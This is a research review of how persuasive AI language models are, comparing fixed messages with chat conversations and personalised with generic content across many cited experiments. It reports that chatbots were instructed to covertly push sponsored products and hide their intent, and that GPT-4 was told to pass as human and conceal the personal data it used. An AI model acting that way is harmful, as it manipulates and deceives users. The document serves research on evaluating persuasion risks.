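# Testing AI persuasion: whether personalised conversation needs its own evaluation, apart from fixed messages

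## Fixed messages, conversations and personal data

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most current research uses large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Researchers test how persuasive these models are in two main ways. In one, people read a message that a model wrote, which does not change in response to them. In the other, people talk with the model, which replies to what they write and may have personal information about them.

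The reading test is simpler to run and repeat, so it would be convenient if its results could stand in for those of the talking test. Whether they can depends on two differences that are easy to confuse, the back-and-forth and the use of personal data.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) counts any change of attitude that results from a communication as persuasion. This definition suits experiments because it only requires measuring attitudes, but it does not distinguish fair from unfair influence.

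Researchers at Google DeepMind rely on a taxonomy from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). It defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which works through threats or irresistible incentives, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's own decision-making. Deception, which means causing false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation. Playing on someone's guilt can also be manipulative, even if it creates no false belief.

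Many philosophical accounts hold that manipulation must be intentional and covert. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative AI output without either condition, so an evaluator doesn't have to decide what a language model intends. They also concede that rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite solid evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

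Manipulation wrongs a person through the process itself, whatever the outcome, while rational persuasion does harm only through its outcome, as when good arguments lead someone to cook a child a nutritious meal that contains an allergen nobody knew about. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measure both propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change. They call the second "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because the change may come from fair argument, manipulation or both, so a large shift in opinion does not prove manipulation. Legal definitions of manipulation add further conditions, such as significant harm.

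Personal data can serve both rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation. Giving a person with a history of burnout reasons to take a break is ordinary rational persuasion. Arguing fairly even requires some tailoring, because an argument in technical language that the listener cannot follow is not rational persuasion. But knowledge about a person can also make manipulation more effective, for instance when a persuader uses frightening claims on somebody prone to anxiety.

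### One proposal in four versions

Suppose a town is about to vote on a £5 daily charge for driving into the centre, and a campaign wants people to vote yes. One of the voters is Ruth, a hospital nurse who works nights. She drives because no buses run when her shift ends, and she has a son with asthma.

1. The campaign posts the same leaflet to every household. It argues for cleaner air, faster buses and money for road repairs.
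2. The campaign has a language model write Ruth a letter of her own, using a profile that lists her job and her son's asthma. The letter opens with children's breathing. Ruth cannot answer it.
3. Ruth opens the campaign's chatbot, which has no information about her. She types that she drives in at nine in the evening and home at six in the morning. The chatbot replies that the charge applies only between seven in the morning and six in the evening, so she would never pay it.
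4. Ruth opens the same chatbot, but this time it has her profile from the start. Its first message is about asthma, and when she brings up her shifts it gives the reply about charging hours as well.

The leaflet and the letter are fixed messages, meaning persuasive texts that do not change in response to the reader. Many papers call them "static". The two chats are conversations, exchanges of several turns in which the system's replies depend on what the person writes. Personalisation means changing the content based on information about the person addressed. When a campaign personalises political messages for individuals or small groups, this is usually called microtargeting.

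A chat without a profile can still be personalised. Nobody gave that chatbot any data about Ruth, yet its argument fitted her better than anything in the letter because she volunteered the fact that mattered. Comparing this chat with the profiled one therefore measures the effect of having personal information from the start, which may be much smaller than the effect of having it at all. Comparing the leaflet directly with the profiled chat changes two things at once, adding both a conversation and a profile, and separating their effects takes an experiment with all four versions.

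"Personalisation" also covers a variety of techniques. Yazan and colleagues draw on an older taxonomy by Hawkins and colleagues. Ruth's letter might use her name, say that the campaign prepared it specially for her, or frame the whole case around hospital shifts. Hawkins and colleagues reserve the word "personalisation" for these techniques, which are meant to win attention and motivation. The letter might instead tell Ruth how many days she drove into the centre last month, which they call feedback, or go straight to the consideration that decides her vote, which they call content matching. This report counts all of these as personalisation, but not changes of manner. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) separates context-based personalisation, which concerns what an AI system tells a user in light of information about that user, from style-based personalisation, which concerns how it speaks.

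Two studies of personalised persuasion can therefore test quite different things. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) summarises how Jake Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study marketing and psychology, sort the differences into four groups: how the persuader gathers information, what type of information it is, how the persuader turns it into a strategy, and how the message reaches the person, including whether the person can respond. Interactivity is one of several choices in this scheme, and a persuader can combine it with any of the others.

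### Where the personal information comes from

Supplied data is personal information that the system receives before it starts, such as age, politics, survey answers or a stored profile. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a typical set in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In the simplest version, they added the participant's initial score on the issue and written explanation of that score to the model's instructions. Richer versions added nine more items, including age, education, party affiliation and how important the participant found the issue.

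Inferred data is what the system works out or draws out during the conversation, such as Ruth's working hours. Inference can also start from supplied data, and it can go wrong. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a user whose supplied data includes hundreds of photos of them at a golf course. Gemini, Google's chatbot, might infer that the user loves golf, when the user loves a son who plays it.

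Memory is information kept from earlier conversations and used in later ones. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared memory with supplied data in an experiment where participants talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot had a summary of a long intake survey. For another, it had a growing summary of the previous days' conversations. For a third, it kept nothing from one day to the next.

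Commercial products mix the sources that this experiment kept apart. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory feature can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's written instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Much of that is supplied data in the sense used here. A single fact can also move from one category to another. Ruth's night shifts are inferred data on Monday, when she mentions them, and memory on Friday, when the chatbot brings them up. They may then become supplied data for a later fixed message, such as an advert. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's privacy policy now covers people's prompts to Meta's AI and the responses they receive.

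These features are why the question is a pressing one. The profiled chat is now an ordinary consumer product:

- Anthropic turns memory on by default for free users and for individual subscribers, though Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude does not store health, politics or religious beliefs unless the user opts in.
- Google launched its connection to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search in January 2026 as an option for paying subscribers in the United States. It opened the feature to free users there within two months, as The Keyword (2026) reported.
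- In October 2026 alone, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced bank-account connections for free users in the United States and iCloud mail and calendar connections on every plan.

The companies present all this as convenience, and a more convenient assistant is not necessarily more persuasive. Researchers cannot tell whether it is from a test in which everyone reads the same text.

### How an experiment yields a persuasive effect

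The standard design is a randomised experiment. In the version that Hackenburg and colleagues used, participants first rated their agreement with three statements on a political issue, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to a persuasive treatment or to a control group, and afterwards everyone answered the same questions again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores at the end:

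$$\text{persuasive effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

If the voters who used the campaign's chatbot finish at an average of 55 and the control group at 48, the effect is 7 percentage points. The control group is needed because opinions can drift without any persuasion, for instance when a survey makes people think about an issue for the first time. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Researchers use the scores from before the treatment mainly to reduce noise. They usually report a 95% confidence interval around the estimate, a range calculated so that if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect.

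An effect is always measured relative to a control group. The control group of Hackenburg and colleagues had no persuasive conversation, while the control group in the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues turned over information cards that favoured one side. A seven-point advantage over one-sided cards is a different finding from a seven-point advantage over no persuasive conversation, because it already compares a conversation with a fixed message.

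Results in percentage points can describe a change in the average score on a 0 to 100 scale or a change in the share of people who agree. If the average rises by 7 points, everyone may have moved a little, or one person in ten may have moved by 70 while the rest did not move. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, report both measures, which can differ widely. If every voter moves from 48 to 55, the average rises by 7 points and the share above the midpoint goes from none to all. A move from 60 to 67 raises the average by the same amount but leaves that share unchanged.

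Some studies report odds instead. For example, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, estimate the odds that a person agrees more with an opponent after a debate. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 40 of 100 voters in the control group and 50 of 100 in the treatment group support the charge, the odds are 40/60, or 0.67, for the control group and 50/50, or 1, for the treatment group. The odds ratio is the second divided by the first, or 1.5.

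The odds ratio here is 1.5, but support rose from 40% to 50%, which is 10 percentage points, or a quarter more. Reading the ratio as "50% more likely" is a mistake that *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* warns about. Converting an odds ratio into points also requires knowing the starting level. The same ratio would raise support from 90% to only about 93%. If one persuasion study reports points and another reports odds, it may be impossible to rank them without their raw numbers.

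### Three tests of whether a separate evaluation is needed

A difference between fixed messages and conversations does not by itself justify evaluating both. The three tests below are this report's own proposal, not an established standard. Each applies once to conversation and once to the use of personal data in conversation, because conversation might need its own evaluation even if the use of personal data does not.

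*Does the size of the effect differ?* Suppose the leaflet moves voters by 4 points and the chat without a profile moves them by 6. A company that tested only leaflets would underestimate its chatbot's effect, and if its safety limit were 5 points, it would wrongly conclude that the chatbot was within the limit. A difference in size is still the easiest kind to handle. If chats moved people one and a half times as far as leaflets on every issue and with every model, evaluators could keep testing leaflets and multiply the results by 1.5.

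If models or methods rank differently in conversations than in fixed messages, multiplying the fixed-message results by a constant won't correct them. For example, if model A scores 5 points with a leaflet and 6 in a chat, while model B scores 4 and 9, a leaflet test would rank A first even though B is more persuasive in a chat. The ranking of methods can change in the same way. Access to a voter's profile might be the best technique for a letter but among the weakest in a chat, where the model can ask the voter directly.

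Two ways of producing the same 7-point effect may need different remedies. An official or a journalist can read a leaflet in full, but the reply about charging hours did not exist until Ruth typed her question. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people do not review the vast number of exchanges between users and AI systems. Restricting access to profiles would remove the asthma argument from the fourth version, but it would not change the reply about charging hours, which depended only on what Ruth wrote.

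## What conversation adds to a fixed message

In the experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*, talking with an AI model changed people's opinions about one and a half times as much as reading a fixed message from the same model. Other experiments found no clear difference. These results depend a lot on what the conversations contained, because most of them gave people far more to read than the fixed message did.

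### The same model in both formats

The team recruited UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They tested 19 models on 707 political stances. They originally reported 76,977 participants, but a February 2026 correction clarified that this was the number of responses, which came from fewer people.

In each conversation, the model argued for a stance that the researchers had chosen. It used one of eight randomly assigned strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts and evidence. People could stop after two turns and still be paid, or continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

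In two of the three experiments, one group only read a message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o raised agreement by 6.1 points over the control group, and a conversation with GPT-4o added another 2.94. For GPT-4.5, the message raised agreement by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. The researchers describe these gains over the message as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. Testing only the messages would have missed roughly a third of the conversations' effect.

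Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, and the rate may have differed between groups, which can bias a comparison. The main results held when Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion.

This is good evidence that the two formats differ, at least for two OpenAI models on British political issues when the fixed message is short. It doesn't show which feature of the conversations made them more persuasive.

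### Two experiments without a clear gain

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's own position in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message customised with the person's survey answers
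- a six-turn conversation that argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that helps people voice their own reasons for changing.

Persuasion did not increase in that order, although the researchers had expected it to, partly because of a theory that people change their minds more when they think hard about an argument. All four versions moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither conversation clearly beat the generic message. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), the motivational interview was often the least effective of the four.

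Argyle and colleagues also checked that the arguments were similar in content and quality across the four versions, which helps separate the effect of interaction from the effect of the arguments. But if conversations normally persuade by bringing in more arguments, keeping the arguments similar removes the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues may have measured.

The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, so they should have detected gains of 2.94 or 3.60 points. However, every kind of persuasion was weaker here than in the British experiments, so a proportional gain would also have been smaller. A 50% gain on a 3-point effect is only 1.5 points, which these experiments could easily have missed. The result is therefore evidence against conversation always adding 3 points, but it is compatible with conversation being one and a half times as persuasive as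 a fixed message.

A medical trial also found no clear difference between a fixed message and a conversation. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. Each participant either read an unrelated short story, patient information by medical experts, or one message by GPT-4.1, or had a motivational interview with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The AI message and the chatbot used the same supplied details about the person, such as age and gender, but differed in format.

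Compared with the short story, the chatbot raised people's intention to take a stool test by 13.8 points on a 100-point scale, the single AI message by 12.9 and the experts' text by 7.5. Sehgal and colleagues warn against concluding from this that one message did as well as a chatbot. Their 90% confidence interval for the chatbot's advantage over the message ran from −3.05 to 4.82 points, so the true difference could be a small loss or a gain larger than that in either British experiment. For colonoscopy, a more invasive test, the interval ran from −4.52 to 1.89, so the largest plausible benefit is smaller. The team had planned to study 1,096 people but stopped early because unscreened volunteers were hard to find.

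Everyone in the trial had to spend at least three minutes on their material. This makes the comparison fairer in one way, but few people outside a trial would spend three minutes on a short health message. If conversations persuade partly by holding people's attention, the time requirement gave the fixed message the same advantage.

The style of the conversations may also have mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues found that deep canvassing, another approach built on listening and asking questions, did significantly worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The chatbot in the screening trial may have been less persuasive for a similar reason. But style can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two conversations Argyle and colleagues tested used direct argument, and it wasn't clearly more persuasive than the generic message either.

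### Campaign adverts and a pooled analysis

Chatbots can also be compared with adverts, the fixed messages that political campaigns already pay for. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports such a comparison, made in August 2025 with 12,988 people. Some watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the proposal with a chatbot.

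The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. Each of the four models tested did better than the video. The British results are changes in an average score, so they are not comparable with these figures.

A second comparison, on the minimum wage, provides weaker evidence because the video advert failed to play. Chen and colleagues instead took an estimate of the advert's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The advert's estimated effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. A follow-up in November 2025 tested newer models but included no advert.

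In the earlier study, which used older models, a chatbot and an advert performed about equally, so the gap may be growing as models improve. A finding that fixed messages are an adequate substitute for conversation could therefore go out of date within a year or two. But the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of interaction, because the video and the chats also differed in medium, length and speaker, any of which could have produced the gap.

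*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. The AI did slightly better relative to humans in interactive studies than in studies of single messages, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

When Hölbling and colleagues also accounted for the AI model and the topic, the interactive format had a large and statistically significant advantage. Their statistical model estimated six quantities from 12 results, and they warn that it may fit noise. They also report five interactive results in one part of the paper and four in another, which matters when there are only 12 results in total.

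This analysis measures the gap in persuasiveness between AI and humans in each format, so even with more studies it would not show how much conversation adds to a fixed message. If AI and humans were equally persuasive and conversation made both twice as persuasive, the gap between them would still be zero. Each of the seven studies also used only one format, so any difference between formats could equally be due to other differences between the studies.

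### How much more people read

In most of these experiments, the people in conversations received a much larger dose of persuasion.

| Experiment | Fixed message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200 words | 7 turns and 9 minutes on average |
| Sehgal and colleagues | about 3.5 minutes on average | about 6.5 minutes on average, with 1,226 words from the chatbot |
| Chen and colleagues | a video of 30 to 60 seconds | typically 7 turns, with 614 words from the chatbot |

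Participants typed an average of only 88 words in the screening trial and a median of 68 in the comparison with adverts. The chatbots wrote roughly nine to fourteen words for every word a participant typed, so these conversations were closer to a long text delivered in instalments, with short comments from the reader, than to an even exchange.

That leaves at least two explanations for the British result. A conversation may persuade more because it answers what the person says, as when the campaign's chatbot told Ruth that the charge didn't apply at the hours she drove. Or it may do so because it contains more material and people spend longer on it. In the second case, evaluators might get similar results from a longer fixed message, if people read it.

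### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues found support for the second explanation. They measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model made in a conversation. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that led to more claims generally persuaded more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 extra points. Personal data added an average of 0.43 points, about as much as one or two extra claims.

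The number of claims probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the formats. At 0.30 points per claim, GPT-4o would have needed to make about ten more claims in a conversation than in its 200-word message to gain 2.94 points, but the average conversation in the experiments contained only 5.6 claims. The number of claims could still explain the gap if GPT-4o made many more claims than the average model, or if the first few claims add more points than later ones.

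A later experiment tested the idea by slowing the AI down. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite competitive debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, they gave about 15 pence more on average after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 than after talking with a canvasser.

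The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore had the AI write about 55 words per reply and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), which left it about as persuasive as debaters who had trained for about eight hours with a coaching tool. People took almost the same number of turns with both versions, so the faster version's advantage did not come from keeping them in the conversation for longer.

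Participants' ratings fit the same explanation. When the AI was slower and briefer, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by about 7 points.

Everyone in this experiment had a conversation, so it can't show how a fixed message would have performed. But the gap between fast, long replies and slow, short ones was larger than the gap between conversations and fixed messages in the British experiments of 2025. "Conversation" is therefore too broad a category for an evaluation. Two tests of the same model could give quite different results just because one limited the length of the model's replies.

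The slower AI still moved people by nearly 10 points with only about 350 words in total, while the 200-word messages in the earlier experiments moved them by 6 or 7. Interaction might therefore add something beyond the amount of material. The evidence is weak, because the later experiment used newer models and issues that debaters had picked as easy to argue.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, a large number of arguments might by itself make a case look strong, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. If the last is right, a model that makes 37 claims gets some of the benefit of personalisation without knowing anything about the person, which would help explain why personal data added so little.

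Chen and colleagues' comparison with adverts complicates this account. They gave some of their chatbots the same instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, and on average it made no clear difference. In their November experiment it seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also rated how heavily each conversation relied on explicit sources, evidence and numbers, and found that this had almost no relationship with persuasion. Opinions changed much more in conversations that urged people to take a concrete step, such as signing a petition.

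These ratings don't overturn the earlier result. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was rather than counting claims. Also, a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person already seems to agree. Still, the instruction was assigned at random and did not help overall, which is a good reason to doubt that filling a conversation with facts works for every model.

### Arguing back

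People can raise objections with a chatbot, which they can't do with a leaflet. Putting an objection into words might strengthen their commitment to it, but it also gives the chatbot a chance to answer. Argyle and colleagues included the motivational interview partly because people who disagree with an argument tend to defend their existing view, and asking them questions was meant to provoke less resistance.

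People seem to resist persuasion less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote every reply. Participants who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people believe an AI's position won't change, so arguing with it seems pointless.

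Since both groups had conversations, this doesn't show that people resist a chatbot less than they resist a text. It does identify disclosure as something that can distort a comparison between the two. In the screening trial, Sehgal and colleagues told the chatbot group that they would be talking with an AI system, but didn't tell readers of the single message who had written it. A difference between those groups could have come from the disclosure as well as from the format.

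Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest in the expert study that long, instant replies may have left people less opportunity to examine the AI's claims and think of answers. Readers of a leaflet can stop at a doubtful sentence for as long as they like, while people chatting with the AI get the next 300 words as soon as they respond. The slower version of the AI differed in both its pause and its number of claims, so the experiment can't separate the effect of too little time from that of too much information.

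### What the chatbot has instructions to do

A shopping experiment suggests that the chat format may do little by itself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so people who chose without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

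People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when using an ordinary search interface that moved sponsored books towards the top. In a chat that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, they chose one 26.8% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

Both figures come from the chat format, so the rise from 26.8% to 61.2% measures the effect of active persuasion. No group saw a search page with equally persuasive descriptions of the sponsored books, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a page would have raised sales by almost as much as the chatbot or by much less. A company that tested its shopping assistant only with neutral instructions would have found it nearly harmless, but that finding would have been useless as soon as an advertiser changed the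 instructions.

The experiment also offers evidence on whether the two formats need different remedies. Shoppers can see which search results are labelled "Sponsored" and scroll past them. When Salvi and colleagues added such labels to the persuasive chat and warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, a drop that was not statistically significant. Without a label or warning, fewer than one in four people reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the share who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, but even fewer people noticed that it was steering them.

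### Which models come out as most persuasive

Multiplying a model's fixed-message result by about 1.5 would reliably estimate its persuasiveness in conversation only if every model gained the same proportion from conversation. The two OpenAI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in both formats had similar proportional gains, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

The rule might not hold for model size. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, in conversation, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found diminishing returns to size for single messages, and they suggest that larger models may gain more in conversation than in fixed text.

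The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because a constant gain for every tenfold increase is itself a diminishing return. Each step takes ten times as much computing as the last. The two results also come from separate experiments with different models. To settle the question, researchers would need to test small and large models in both formats on the same issues, but the fixed messages in the 2025 experiments came only from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

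Size also predicted persuasiveness poorly among the commercial models, which their developers train further in different ways after the main stage of training. In conversation, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 points, compared with 8.62 for the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger.

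Model rankings can also change with the instructions. In the November experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 had the largest estimated effect of the four models when simply told to persuade and the smallest when told to concentrate on facts, although the margins of error were wide. If a new prompt can reorder models within one format, there is little reason to assume that their order will be the same in another format.

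Short messages probably also hide differences between models because they leave less room for factual claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation when its instructions emphasised facts. Fitting that many into a 200-word message would leave fewer than eight words on average for each. If the number of claims is what made this version more persuasive, a test that uses only short messages would greatly understate how much it differs from its predecessor in conversation.

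## What personal data adds to a fixed message

Giving a language model facts about a reader doesn't reliably make its text more persuasive than a good message written for everyone. A large political experiment found no overall gain, while some studies of adverts and charity appeals did find one. Using facts about the wrong person tends to make a text less persuasive, and several studies that report successful tailoring compared tailored texts only with these mismatched ones.

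### How a model writes for one reader

Personalising a message starts with choosing which personal data to use. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used ten facts of the sort campaigns can find in voter databases, such as age, education, occupation, religion and party. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) mostly used personality. Participants rated 30 statements about themselves, which gave each person a score on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

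The researchers then put the data into a prompt. Hackenburg and Margetts's software inserted one to nine of a participant's answers into a request for about 200 words to persuade "person X". They also gave GPT-4 a standing instruction to use these details to choose its arguments, tone and style, but never to mention them, and to pass as human.

In their last study, Matz and colleagues reduced each person's profile to the trait furthest from average. For someone at the 40th percentile for openness, the 70th for extraversion and the 15th for conscientiousness, ChatGPT wrote a message aimed at a person low in conscientiousness. The team had first tried using whole profiles, but ChatGPT just wrote one sentence for each trait.

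Tailoring can change both the wording and the reasons a text gives. The generic advert for a weekend in Rome offered history, food and famous landmarks. The version for people low in conscientiousness suggested sleeping in and forgetting schedules, while the version for extraverts promised new friends and nightlife until sunrise.

### Matching adverts to personality

Matz and colleagues ran seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. In the first, 120 people compared an iPhone advert written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" with one for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted the participants were, the more they favoured the first advert. The same matching worked for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. Across all seven experiments, 20 of the 33 effects tested were statistically significant.

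*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) similarly found that political adverts persuaded better when they suited the reader's level of openness.

Only one of the seven experiments by Matz and colleagues included a generic advert. The 297 participants had taken the personality test months earlier, so the researchers could prepare an advert for each of them. When the researchers compared only the first advert each person saw, tailoring raised the amount people said they would spend on a trip to Rome by $117, on a scale up to $2,000. When they compared each person's answers to the tailored and generic adverts, the gain was $58. People also rated the tailored Rome advert as more effective in both comparisons. For Nike sneakers, neither comparison showed a significant gain on either measure.

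Tailoring therefore beat a generic text for one of the two products, and the researchers measured only what people said, not what they bought. Length may also have helped the tailored adverts. The generic Rome advert that Matz and colleagues print as an example has about 70 words, while their three tailored examples have about 95 to 120.

Telling people that a message was tailored did little to weaken its effect. In another of the experiments, some participants learned that an AI had written the adverts for particular personalities, and they still tended to prefer the adverts that matched their own traits. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found a similar result with pop-up warnings on political adverts.

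### A strong generic message

Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to act as an expert in political persuasion whether or not it had personal data, which gave the generic message a better chance of persuading. In July 2023, 8,587 Americans either read nothing or read one message on one of four issues. The message was generic, tailored to the reader, or tailored to attributes the reader did not have (mismatched personalisation). The table gives the persuasive effect of each type of message in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

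| Issue | Generic | Tailored | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They did significantly worse on China and NATO. The renewable energy result is weak evidence about tailoring, because most participants already supported that position and no message changed their views much.

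More data didn't clearly help either. Each additional attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and no single attribute was more useful than the others. In the later experiments by Argyle and colleagues, described above, a message customised with survey answers was likewise not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. First, the same arguments on these issues may work best for almost everybody. Microtargeting can only work if different people respond to different messages, and earlier research suggests that such differences are often small. Second, GPT-4 may have had a poor grasp of what particular groups believe. Third, it may have known a group's typical view but treated every member as typical, producing messages that readers found stereotyped or off-putting.

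### "When", not "if"

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality experiments, responded with a letter titled *We Need to Understand "When" Not "If" Generative AI Can Enhance Personalized Persuasion*. They argued that the lack of a gain was to be expected, because GPT-4 had barely tailored the messages and because simple demographic facts were a poor basis for tailoring compared with rich psychological information.

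Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had already reported that readers hardly noticed the tailoring. Readers of a tailored message were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to say it would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. But weak tailoring can't be the whole explanation. The mismatched messages had only half the effect of the generic ones, so the instruction to tailor must have changed the texts enough to alter how well they persuaded.

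They rejected the second point. Party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and campaigns have this information but rarely have voters' personality scores. They also denied claiming that personalisation never works. Their original paper had said that better models or other methods might find a gain.

Asking "when" is reasonable, but it leads to a testable claim only if someone names the conditions in advance. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (Teeny and Matz, 2026) takes a step towards this with the scheme described earlier for sorting studies. In the Kellogg Insight article about this work, Teeny suggests that demographics may be too broad and that too much personalisation may feel creepy. The article also states that individualised messages generally beat generic ones, a stronger claim than the evidence here supports.

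### Donation appeals for the wrong person

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested demographic tailoring again, this time with charity donations. The study divided Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote short social media posts for cancer charities, some generic and some tailored to a particular group. Each participant saw six posts on one page and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the six charities and themselves.

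The mismatched posts were written for people about as different from the reader as the categories allowed. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see posts written for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, the tailored posts raised no more money than the generic ones, and the mismatched posts raised the least. In the second, with 642 people, each tailored post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. Tailored posts in the second experiment therefore raised about a quarter of a cent more per post than generic ones.

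Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves, whereas the students in the first had written for groups they often didn't belong to. This can explain only the results for human-written posts, because the second experiment reused the AI-written posts from the first. The AI's tailored posts also did better relative to its generic ones than in the first experiment, although their advantage narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the difference between the experiments may therefore be due to chance.

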